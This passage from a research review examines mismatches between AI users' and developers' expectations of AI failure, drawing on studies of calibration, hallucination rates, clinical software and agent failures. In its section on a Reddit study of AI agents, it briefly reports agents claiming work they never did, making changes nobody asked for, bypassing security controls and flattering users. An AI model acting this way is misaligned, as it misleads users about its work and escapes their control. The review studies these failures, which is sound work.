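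In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore ran the survey in stages, training a small language model, BERT, after each one to find pairs more likely to change people's estimates. BERT eventually became fairly good at predicting whether a pair would do so, with an ROC area of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. People evidently generalise in similar ways, so a developer could in principle use such a predictor before release to find tasks that users will wrongly expect the product to handle. GPT-4 did less well when asked to stand in for users, scoring 0.64 after seeing ten examples.

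Over 10,000 random pairs of questions, BERT predicted, on average, a 46% chance that people's beliefs would change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. The difficulty of the questions also seemed to matter. In one pair, failing a basic question about colour was likely to change people's expectations about a complex chemistry question, while passing it was not. That would be sensible reasoning about a student, who is unlikely to answer the hard question after failing the easy one.

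*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* also found that people expect AI to resemble humans. In that 2025 experiment, participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, and their average predictions were substantially closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. The experiment concerned choices rather than right and wrong answers, but the same expectation would lead people to assume that AI fails in the ways humans do.

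Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, did not meet such expectations. Respondents who saw a correct answer to a problem about footballers swapping positions became more confident that a model would solve an almost identical problem, but Llama-2 got the second problem wrong. It also answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy correctly but failed to pick out which of two short stories described something clearly morally wrong.

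### Why a stronger model can do worse where people use it

A benchmark gives every model the same questions. Outside the laboratory, people choose which questions to give a model, and they choose partly by what they believe it can do. Vafa and colleagues write the two kinds of performance as

benchmark: Σ *p*(*x*) · *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

in use: Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) · *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

where *t* is 1 if model *f* answers question *x* correctly and 0 if it does not. The share of each question in the benchmark, *p*, is fixed. The share in use, *h*, depends on the model, so a better model can attract questions that it cannot answer.

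Their example has two models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, a gap that no maths teacher would expect. Suppose a user asks each model 100 questions of each kind they think it can answer. The user sees that the first model can do only arithmetic, and gets 100 right answers from it. The user assumes that the second can do all three kinds, and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. At Marvin's stakes, where a right answer gains 4 cents and a wrong one loses 16, the first model earns $4 and the second loses $8, although the second is right on every question that the first gets right. If a wrong answer cost only 4 cents, the two would earn the same.

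The paper proves that a reversal is possible for any two models of which one is right wherever the other is, as long as neither is always right or always wrong. Whether it happens with real models depends on what people believe. The researchers tested eight models by scoring how well people's beliefs matched each model's answers:

score = *y* · *b* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, *b* is the person's belief that it will be right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. A higher α represents a more cautious user. The user relies on the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. The researchers then divided the total by the largest possible score, so a perfect score is 1.

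| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds and the worst at 99%. At 99%, almost all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the score is roughly how much people doubted the model, on average, on questions it went on to miss. GPT-4 probably scored low because a strong model answers more of the first questions correctly, which raises people's expectations for the second question, including when the model is about to get it wrong.

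This is weaker evidence than the mathematical argument. At the 99% threshold, GPT-4's score differs by only 0.013 from that of Alpaca, the best model there, and the scores come from 500 sampled pairs and from beliefs that BERT predicted rather than ones people reported about these models. The division also removes GPT-4's main advantage, its lower error rate. Suppose a weak model misses 600 of 1,000 questions and people accept 61% of its wrong answers, while a strong model misses 200 and people accept 63%. People then accept 366 wrong answers from the weak model and 126 from the strong one. The experiment therefore suggests that people are slightly worse at spotting a strong model's errors, but not that they accept more errors from it overall.

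All eight models are now several generations old, so the ranking is out of date. The way people generalise may last longer, though according to the paper it will probably change as they get to know the technology.

### Confidence that users cannot see

People also judge an answer by how it reads. Developers have more information, because a language model assigns each possible answer a probability that gives some indication of whether it is right. Chat windows do not normally show these probabilities. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the model's confidence, measured as the probability it assigned to its chosen answer, with people's estimates of how likely that answer was to be correct. People based their estimates only on the question and the model's explanation.

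The study had 301 participants, who each judged 40 answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions. For the trivia, the researchers measured the model's confidence by asking it whether its own answer was true and recording the probability it gave to "true".

To measure calibration, they used expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts *N* judgements into bands by confidence, compares the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right, and averages the gaps according to the size of the bands:

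ECE = Σ (|*B*ₘ| / *N*) · |conf(*B*ₘ) − acc(*B*ₘ)|

Suppose a user judges 100 answers. The user is 90% confident in 60 of them, of which 39 (65%) are right, and 50% confident in the other 40, of which 18 (45%) are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.17, so the user's confidence is off by 17 percentage points on average. The error does not show whether the user's confidence was too high or too low.

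For discrimination, the researchers used the ROC area, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The same user judged 57 correct answers and 43 wrong ones, which makes 2,451 pairs. The correct answer received more confidence in 858 pairs and the same amount in 1,215. Counting ties as half, the area is 0.60, not much better than guessing. The participants who read the models' ordinary explanations did about as well:

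| Model | Questions | ROC area, model's confidence | ROC area, people's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Anyone who could see the probabilities could therefore have warned users about many of the wrong answers, but the explanations conveyed little of this information. People's calibration error was also much larger than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people were too confident.

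The choice of questions may have exaggerated that overconfidence. The researchers chose questions across levels of model confidence, so the set had more low-confidence answers than a random sample would. The models answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly, so a participant who expected their usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. This matters less for discrimination, which depends only on how people rank the answers.

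Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not significantly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers on it (0.60 versus 0.58). But most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, so the result is weak evidence of how well a nurse would judge an answer about nursing.

### Changing the wording

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations of three lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence followed the wording closely and also rose with length, but longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. With GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a typical bare statement had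 nine.

The researchers then estimated what would happen if the model's wording matched its confidence. They kept only the responses where the two already matched, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. People's calibration and discrimination both improved on these responses, though a gap generally remained. But no participant had used a model that always matched its wording to its confidence. People who did might learn to rely on the wording more, or might stop noticing it after seeing the same phrases many times.

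Matched wording improved participants' judgements, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39%. A radiologist can reread a doubtful scan, but these participants had no comparable way to check an answer they doubted.

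The remedy also depends on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, studied eleven more recent models, including GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. They mainly examined the confidence that models state in their answers, which users can see, rather than the hidden probabilities. On average, the models stated 88% confidence but were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard question sets, such as logic problems from a law school admission test, and mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

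Those sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers also built a test in which only the difficulty changes. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the real probability. On average, the models stated 34% for the one-year margin, when the real figure was 10%, and 81% for the 20-year margin, when it was 92%.

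This pattern could mislead an operator who tests a model on easy cases before relying on it for hard ones. The operator would find the model's stated confidence, if anything, too low on the easy cases, and would then trust it on the hard ones, where it is too high.

The eleven models also differed greatly. In the life-table test, Claude Haiku 3 stated an average confidence of 80% when the real probability was 53%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stated 53% when it was 54%. The correlation between stated confidence and real probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, and 0.48 for the other six. Newer models have since replaced all eleven, but the spread is a reason to check the accuracy of each model's stated confidence before showing it to users.

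### Do errors on easy tasks count for more?

If people expect a model to find the same tasks difficult as they do, an error on an easy task should lower their opinion of it more than an error on a hard one. According to a summary by Anthis and colleagues, Raphaël Raux and Bnaya Dreyfuss's *Human Learning about AI* (2025) found that people gave lower estimates of accuracy when an error came on an easy task. Anthis and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Andrea Papenmeier and colleagues, which reached a similar result with tasks described to participants as easy, difficult or impossible.

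In Anthis and colleagues' own diagram experiment, by contrast, people's bids for the tool did not differ significantly with the kind of error they had seen. The researchers staged the errors, so the result does not depend on the quality of a particular model.

The two findings may not conflict. The difference in bids was about 1 cent in the expected direction, with a standard error of about 1 cent, so the true difference could plausibly range from zero to about 3 cents. Two additional errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents. The experiment rules out a large effect of easy errors on bids, but their effect could still be as large as that of two additional errors.

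The studies also measured different things, since Raux and Dreyfuss looked at estimates of accuracy, while bids measure how much participants would pay. A participant can think less of a tool and still find it worth 24 cents. The diagram experiment gives this explanation some support. Participants also rated statements about AI before and after, such as "Using AI increases my productivity", and the kind of error did make a significant difference to these ratings (p = 0.036). But the test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The statements were also about AI in general, not the accuracy of the tool that drew the diagrams.

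Familiarity with AI may also matter. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five errors on easy diagrams bid significantly less than those who saw five on hard ones. They also bid 9 cents less than people who had seen the same errors but followed AI regularly. Someone who has heard that AI is very good at some things and very bad at others has less reason to be surprised by errors on easy diagrams. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the result held after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

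The number of attempts people saw could also explain the result. Respondents in the survey by Vafa and colleagues saw a single answer, so after a failure on an easy question they had to guess how the model would do on hard ones. Participants in the diagram experiment all saw ten attempts. Those who saw the tool fail on the simplest diagrams also saw it succeed on more complex ones, so they didn't have to guess. If this explanation is right, errors on easy tasks should influence people most when they have seen very little of a system. Anthis and colleagues did not vary the number of attempts, so their data cannot confirm this or rule it out.

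People who ignore an AI after an obvious mistake may have been less likely to follow it anyway. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined cases where an AI contradicted something a participant was nearly certain of and the participant barely changed their estimate. On the next task, participants changed their estimate after seeing the AI's recommendation in 11% of cases, compared with 22% otherwise. After the researchers allowed for differences between participants, rounds and starting beliefs, the gap shrank to less than one percentage point and was no longer significant, though a small reduction in movement towards the AI's recommendation remained. Much of the original gap probably reflected people who seldom changed their minds. A manager who sees staff ignoring a tool after a silly error could similarly overestimate the error's effect.

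The difference between estimates and bids has the most direct support of these explanations, but that support is still weak. In a better test, researchers would randomly vary how many attempts people see, then ask each person for both an estimate and a bid on every task.

### Knowing how the model works

In *From Use to Oversight*, people who received an explanation of how the model works left more errors in their cover letters than people who did not. The writing assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model from 2023, but its age matters little here because the researchers planted the errors themselves. Whenever a participant asked for help, the assistant offered up to five suggestions, and the researchers aimed to put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five.

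One group watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other watched a nine-minute version, which also explained that a language model produces a list of suggestions, that the software filters the list, and that the text already on the page affects the model's output. The second group's letters needed more corrections per word, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and the group accepted more of the flawed suggestions relative to the length of its letters. But both groups asked for, accepted and edited suggestions at similar rates, and the researchers rated their letters about equally for relevance, flow and tone.

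All the participants noticed mistakes in some suggestions, so the longer video did not simply leave people unaware of the problem. The paper suggests that understanding the system made them trust it too much, or that they paid more attention to what a suggestion said than to its spelling. Another possible reason is that the video mentioned software that filters the suggestions. Viewers may have assumed that it removes mistakes and not checked for them, although the developer had left that check to users.

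This finding is tentative. In a pilot with eight people, the result was reversed. Flawed suggestions made up 22% of those accepted by people who had learned only how to use the assistant, and 11% of those accepted by people who had also learned how it worked. In the main study, 67% of the people taught only how to use the assistant were native English speakers, compared with 42% of those also taught how it worked. The researchers found no sign that this difference explained the result, but with 24 people in each group they could easily have missed an effect.

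Even participants who understood the mechanism perfectly could not have known which suggestions to distrust, because the software placed the mistakes at random. Knowing that about two in five suggestions contained a mistake would have helped them more.

### Expectations learned on another model

People who do learn how a model fails may find that the lesson does not apply to the next one. An example is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it did not know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test run by an independent firm, measures this with what the firm calls the hallucination rate:

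hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it did not get right, not to half of all questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the test has 3,000 open-ended questions, and the firm scores accuracy separately.

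The two Gemini rates below come from the test's results page in autumn 2026. The other two come from the firm's articles: *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, published in October, gave the rate for Claude Opus 5.5, and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, published in November, gave the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
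| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |

Suppose that two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the remaining 40, the first model, with a rate of 4%, gives about 2 wrong answers, and the second, with a rate of 59%, gives about 24. If neither gives partial answers, fewer than 3% of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with 28% of the second's. A caseworker who learned from the first model that answers are nearly always right will rely far too much on the second, while one who learned to check everything when using the second will waste time on the first.

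Claude Opus 5.5 often guessed, yet it came second on the test's net score, which rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones. Users therefore cannot infer from a model's general ability how it will behave when it does not know an answer.

The rate also changes between versions from the same company. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. For Google's models, a newsletter article, *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*, gave 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported a drop of 38 percentage points for the next version. Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% is not strictly comparable because it comes from a later edition of the test, which left out questions that had become too easy.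 Even so, a person who formed their expectations on Gemini 3 Pro would be badly wrong about Carbon. A company may switch the model behind its product without changing the screen, and the operator would then have no sign that their old habits are no longer appropriate.

Published figures can add to the confusion because different measures share a name. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI's own hallucination figure for GPT-6 Astra went from 4.2% to 2% on launch day. Artificial Analysis gave the same model 51%. Its test counts errors only among questions the model failed to answer correctly, so both figures could be correct if OpenAI counted errors among all answers. Operators who had seen only the 2% figure would have little reason to check for invented facts, and those who had seen only the 51% figure might think that half of everything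 the model wrote was false.

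## Interviews and surveys of both groups

In the experiments described so far, researchers did not ask developers when they expected their own system to fail. Researchers can use interviews and surveys to ask both groups this question, but they have rarely done so about a single product. The closest example is from two English hospitals that tried software for reading heart scans.

### Two accounts of the same software

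Baillie, Stewart-Lord and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 clinicians, nine patients and five people at the company behind EchoGo Pro for *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*. EchoGo Pro analyses stress echocardiograms, which are ultrasound scans taken while the heart is working hard, for signs of coronary artery disease. Both hospitals in the study used the software in trials, so clinicians read the scans themselves as well as receiving its reports. They could therefore compare their own readings with the software's, which few operators get to do.

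The company's staff stressed the substantial evidence behind the product. The clinicians knew that the software had been trained on thousands of images, but some doubted that those images resembled the ones they take on an ordinary day. Their doubts arose because the software rejected many scans, including some that the clinicians thought were good. It usually accepted scans of straightforward patients but often rejected those of more complex patients. One clinician said that staff ended up sending only "the clearest and best images".

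The company advised clinicians on taking acceptable images, and some had less trouble over time. But the advice could conflict with normal practice. Clinicians use a contrast agent to improve a poor image, and they were told to avoid it if they could because the software seemed to accept more scans taken without it.

Rejecting a scan is safer than misreading it, so a developer could reasonably count rejection as a safeguard, but the clinician still has a patient without a report. If the software rejects 20 scans in 100 and reads 72 of the other 80 correctly, the company can truthfully report 90% accuracy, while the clinic gets a correct report for 72% of its patients. If the rejected scans come mostly from complex patients, the clinic also loses the second opinion for the patients where it might have wanted one most.

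Rejections also lengthened the time needed to get an acceptable image, so patients spent longer on dobutamine, the drug that makes the heart work harder during the test. An accuracy figure doesn't measure this effect on patients, which one clinician judged to be small "but certainly not absent".

The two groups disagreed most sharply about missed disease. The developers believed the software could detect changes that clinicians could not, and one compared it to getting "an expert helper". But in several cases the clinicians saw disease in a scan that the software had called normal or low-risk, and further tests proved them right. One clinician recalled a patient who went on to have bypass surgery. None of the clinicians had known the software to find disease they had missed.

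These cases prove that the software can miss serious disease, but they don't reliably show whether it misses more than the clinicians do. When the two disagreed, the hospitals followed the clinicians. If only a clinician saw disease, the patient had more tests, which could prove the clinician right. If only the software reported disease, the patient probably went home, and nobody would have found out if the software was right. Suppose each had caught ten cases that the other missed. The hospitals would have confirmed the clinicians' ten and few or none of the software's, and the clinicians would have concluded in good faith that they were better.

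The developers also expected the software to reassure inexperienced clinicians, who would then refer fewer cases to senior colleagues. Some of the clinicians feared that junior staff would accept its reports without question. These predictions are nearly the same, because in both a junior clinician relies on the report and asks for less help. Whether that is good or bad depends on how often the report is wrong, so reliable figures on misses would do much to settle both this argument and the one about missed disease.

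The two groups did agree that the software was an aid to the clinician, who remained legally responsible for the diagnosis, and both doubted that it would shorten appointments. One developer accepted that clinicians needed to understand the software's decisions better but said that explaining each one would take too long. The clinicians also said that the software might underestimate the risk to a patient whose history or behaviour during the test would worry a doctor, because it works only from images and measurements.

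The only five people the study interviewed on the developers' side were the chief operating officer, a director of research operations, a project manager, a services director and a cardiac physiologist who worked on research and education. Judging by their titles, none of them trained the model, and the engineers who did may have been more cautious. Baillie and colleagues also kept the developers' comments on implementation for a separate paper. The interviews took place in 2023, so the software may have improved since.

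Other researchers have spoken to both groups without setting out to compare them. For *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) recruited 28 clinicians, six AI developers and six administrators in one group of English hospitals. They analysed the transcripts under five preset headings, including efficiency and bias, none of which covers how developers' expectations differ from clinicians'.

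### What developers rate as important

Surveys reach more developers, but the people surveyed don't all work with the same product. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied people who build software on models that others trained. They interviewed 16 of these developers and listed eight concerns about failure. Another 86 rated the importance of addressing each one, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (extremely important). The researchers then looked for the same eight concerns in 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI.

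| Concern | Average importance | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the fine-tuning data (used to adapt the model) | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Data leaks and privacy breaches | 4.55 | 2.1% |
| Content of the original training data | 4.52 | 0.5% |
| Storage and handling of data | 4.35 | 3.1% |
| Malicious use | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Reliability and robustness | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 4.24 | 32.4% |
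| Irresponsible or unintended use | 4.21 | 30.9% |

The three concerns that developers rated lowest appear most often in the incidents. Across all eight concerns, the rank correlation between developers' importance ratings and incident frequency is about −0.7. Gao and colleagues single out irresponsible or unintended use, which includes over-reliance, as a concern that developers pay too little attention to.

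The ratings support this only weakly. All eight averages lie within 0.35 of a point of each other, near the top of the scale. 81% of developers called irresponsible use very or extremely important, and only 78% said the same of harmful output, so irresponsible use does not rank last by that measure. Developers also rated importance, not likelihood. A developer might expect users to rely on the software too much and still believe that preventing this is the hospital's job.

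The way the researchers coded the incidents explains more of the pattern. Two of them gave each incident one or more of the eight labels. They began with two rounds of 50 incidents, discussing their choices, and then worked independently in batches of 100, settling disagreements as they arose. After the first two rounds, their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.71. Kappa compares the observed rate of agreement, *p*ₒ, with the rate expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

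κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

If chance alone would produce agreement on half the labels, for example, a kappa of 0.7 means that the coders agreed on 85% of them. That is good agreement, but individual labels can still be disputed.

The shares in the table add up to about 154% because an incident could have several labels. Unreliable software and irresponsible use occurred together in 15.1% of all incidents, about half of the irresponsible-use cases. If a hospital relied on a faulty tool without checking it, the incident would get both labels. The irresponsible-use label also covers decisions that operators don't make. In one of the researchers' examples, the deploying company chose to let software dismiss employees without human review.

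The labels also mix causes with effects. Poor training data can cause biased output, but news reports describe the output and seldom mention the data. The incident then counts as biased output, so data problems, the developers' top concern, seem hardly ever to cause trouble. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the database under-reports failures involving data because it records what users and the public can see.

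The shares also aren't failure rates. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses, and the database doesn't count uses. It also includes only failures that someone submitted, usually with news coverage. Suppose that radiologists wrongly accept a haemorrhage tool's output 1,000 times in a year and the press reports two of the cases, while a chatbot insults customers 40 times and the press reports 20. The database would contain ten times as many insults as wrongly accepted scans, although the wrongly accepted scans were 25 times as common. The incidents recorded also depend on the database. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a small set of incidents from two databases and found only six of 30 in both.

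The 270 incidents of irresponsible or unintended use prove that such failures recur, but not that the surveyed developers underestimate them, because most of the incidents involved other people's products. A fifth of the incidents concerned safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars, compared with 9% of the projects the developers described.

The developers' reported practices are more informative than their ratings of importance. On a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (a critical priority), they rated testing for problems in the model's behaviour at 3.22 and testing for misuse at 2.94, a statistically significant difference. Collecting users' feedback about failures scored lowest of all the practices surveyed, at 2.86, and about one developer in eight never did it. One interviewee admitted working on the problems they could see but not on those they hadn't expected. Feedback from operators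 is an obvious way to learn about unexpected problems, so developers who don't collect it will probably keep missing failures that only operators encounter.

### What users of AI agents report

*Babysitting AI Agents* studies failures from the users' side, using 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. The researchers sorted an initial 120 failure reports by hand, used a language model to look for kinds of failure they had missed, and ended up with 23 categories. These include claiming work the agent never did, making changes nobody asked for, bypassing a security control, and continuing to run without making progress. The researchers did not count failures on tasks that were beyond the agent's ability.

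A classifier then found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts. The most common, at 15%, was continuing to run without making progress. These shares have the same weakness as the incident counts, since people post about what annoys or surprises them, and the collection leaned towards programming communities. The researchers therefore used the posts only to identify kinds of failure, and used a separate study of 73 experienced users, nearly half of them software engineers, to estimate how common each kind is.

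Each participant first described, unprompted, a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 gave a specific account that fitted the definition of a failure, and the answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each then read short scenarios illustrating five of the categories and said whether each had happened to them. For every category, at least one person said it had. Of the 16 people asked about agents that flatter or apologise too much, 13 had encountered one, but nobody had mentioned this unprompted. Across the categories, how often people recalled a failure unprompted had almost no correlation with how many said they had experienced it when asked (−0.06).

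The limited coverage is partly expected, because 36 people who each named one of 23 categories at random would cover only about 18 on average, and fewer if some categories were more common than others. The lack of correlation matters more, though it is also uncertain because the numbers are small. If it holds, a manager who asks staff where a tool goes wrong will hear about real failures, but the failures staff mention most often will not necessarily be the most frequent.

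Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They expected more serious failures to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between the two ratings across the categories. They rated bypassing security controls and exposing private information as the most serious. This is a concern for anyone who relies on operators to catch serious failures, but the ratings are opinions, and nobody tested whether participants actually missed the serious failures more often.

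The pattern may partly reflect whether participants had experienced the failures they rated. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious, by 0.6 of a point on a five-point scale, and as easier to notice, by about 0.5, than people who had only imagined it. Few participants had experienced a security bypass or a leak, so most ratings of these failures come from people imagining them. The paper compares this gap to research on risky choices, in which people give more weight to a risk they have read about than to the same risk learned from experience. If that applies to developers, who learn of many failures from reports and logs, they could take a failure more seriously than operators even when both groups have the same information. But the participants were heavy users of agents, so the study may have missed people who stopped using agents after a very serious failure.

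How noticeable a failure is also distorts estimates of how common it is, because people can report only what they noticed. If two failures each happen to the same ten of 15 users, but nine notice the first and two notice the second, a survey will show rates of 9 in 15 and 2 in 15. In the study, only one person in 14 reported that an agent had exposed private information, but others may have had data leak without finding out.

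### Research attention as a stand-in for developers' beliefs

The same researchers then checked which of the 23 failures other researchers study by searching for seven signs of an active field, such as a survey paper, a benchmark or a regular workshop. They found 214 examples and used them to score each failure from 0 (studied only in work that predates language models) to 3 (has an established community studying agents that act for a user). Failures that more participants had experienced tended to score lower (correlation −0.46).

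At one extreme, 11 of 17 participants had seen an agent keep running without making progress, but the search found only one of the seven signs of an active field for this failure. At the other, one of 14 participants had experienced exposure of private information, which was among the three highest-scoring categories. The individual figures are rough because each category had so few raters. Eleven of 17, for example, is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

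*Babysitting AI Agents* argues that research need not follow what users run into most, and it does not conclude that researchers are studying the wrong things. A leak of private data can harm many people at once, so it deserves attention even if it is rare. The paper also suggests that researchers may study what is easiest to evaluate. Only 20 of the 214 examples looked at agents acting for a user whose expectations mattered.

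Published research is only indirect evidence of what developers expect, so it cannot by itself show that developers and users worry about different failures. Many researchers build no products, and companies do not publish all of their own tests. An engineer who knows that an agent tends to get stuck can add a time limit without writing a paper about it. Even if many papers cover data leaks, the makers of a particular agent may not expect it to leak.

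Inconsistent vocabulary may also explain some of the correlation. Researchers have no agreed name for when a system keeps running without making progress, and papers call it an "infinite agentic loop" or "semantic livelock". Work scattered across several names is harder to find and has no workshop of its own, so the category gets a low score even if many people are working on it.

On data leaks, though, the proxy matches what developers say directly. The developers surveyed by Gao and colleagues rated leaks second among their eight concerns, although leaks accounted for only 2.1% of incidents. In both studies, which used different methods, experts paid close attention to a failure that few users reported. This could be a sensible division of labour, since users cannot catch a leak they never see. Users can see when a system gets stuck, however, so they are well placed to tell the developer.

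### What the public sees and misses

Most people experience AI through its answers, and this seems to determine which failures they think of. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* reports a survey of 960 people in the United States in August 2025, 93% of whom used generative AI. Each read about a use of a fictional chatbot, such as finding a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy. Half read only that and had to say what might go wrong. The rest also read what did go wrong. In the allergy example, the recipe contained nuts.

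Of the answers about what might go wrong, 27% mentioned made-up information and 28% mentioned otherwise poor output. Few people mentioned malicious use, the way companies collect and use data, or companies' failure to explain a model's limits. One participant described AI as "non biased and fact based". People who did not use generative AI raised data collection more often than those who did, and this concern may be why some of them avoid the technology.

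The developers in the survey by Gao and colleagues ranked the content of training data first. Each group seems to think first of the part of the system it handles, which is the data for developers and the answers for users. The two surveys asked different questions, so the contrast is only suggestive. In interviews, 13 of the 16 developers also talked about harmful or biased output, so they are aware of what users see.

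The public's blind spots may be smaller than they appear. Most scenarios asked participants to imagine themselves as the user, and few people imagine themselves having bad intentions. The categories were also disputable. Four specialists in responsible AI reviewed each scenario, and for three of the 24 scenarios at least two of them disagreed with the researchers about which failure the scenario showed. One specialist could not tell when a use of a general-purpose chatbot would count as "unanticipated". It is hard to blame the public for not mentioning a category that specialists find unclear.

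Participants named different dangers depending on the task, even when the underlying failure was the same. In a trivia quiz, they associated a lapse of common sense with wasted time or a false belief, but in the nut-free recipe they associated it with bodily injury. One person who had used AI for recipes said they would not do so for someone with an allergy. When people don't know how often a system fails, it is sound to decide what to check by the harm a mistake would do. This approach can also lead developers and operators to misunderstand each other, because a developer may warn of "failures of commonsense reasoning" while a cook thinks of the same problem as a danger to one guest.

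The survey also asked who should deal with the harms of generative AI. Nearly half the participants named governments or regulators, nearly half named AI companies, and 12% named users. Gao and colleagues interviewed a developer who used disclaimers to avoid responsibility for failures. If a company relies on a disclaimer and a user expects the company to have dealt with the problem, each will leave the checking to the other. But the survey participants answered in their own words, so someone who did not mention users may still think that users should check.

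### What people can and cannot report

Interviews are a good way to learn people's reasons. A hospital's records could show that clinicians overruled the heart-scan software, but not that they did so because the technology was new and they trusted their own reading more. Interviews also reveal what each group assumes about other people, such as how junior staff will behave, which a test of the software alone would not show.

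Small interview studies are much worse at showing that a group does *not* hold a belief than at showing that it does. Suppose one in ten developers and one in ten clinicians worry about the same failure. The chance that at least one person interviewed has this worry is 81% among 16 clinicians (1 − 0.9¹⁶) but only 41% among five developers (1 − 0.9⁵). The worry could easily come up only among the clinicians and look like a difference between the groups. The conflicting statements that Baillie and colleagues recorded are therefore better evidence of a mismatch than any topic that only one group raised.

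People also have reasons to adjust what they say about their beliefs. Staff at a company that sells heart-scan software have a commercial interest in its evidence base, and clinicians who call themselves "the gold standard" have a professional interest in remaining so. These interests don't make their statements false, but a developer may express less doubt in an interview than in private.

A more serious problem is that none of these studies asked developers and operators to make the same prediction about the same system, such as how many of the next 100 scans it would reject. Without such predictions, researchers can show that the two groups disagree, but not by how much or which is more accurate.

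Even an honest severity rating can leave out most of the effort a failure wastes. Two participants in the study of AI agents described throwing away work that an agent had done without permission or had made needlessly complicated, and one of them redid the task by hand. They rated these failures as slightly serious and not at all serious, and both expected to delegate to an agent again. A researcher timing them at work would have recorded the lost effort.

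## Field studies of systems in use

To learn what people do when a system fails, researchers need to observe people making decisions or examine records of those decisions, because interviews only record what people say they do. Some of the most useful records come from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault gave staff wrong risk scores for more than two years.

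### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

When somebody reports suspected neglect, a call worker decides whether to screen the report in, which sends an investigator to the family, or screen it out. Since August 2016, the worker has also had a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses hundreds of items in county records. Two models estimate how likely each child is to enter foster care and how likely the child is to be reported again, and the worker sees the highest score. If the foster-care score is 18 or more, the tool marks the report as a mandatory screen-in, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

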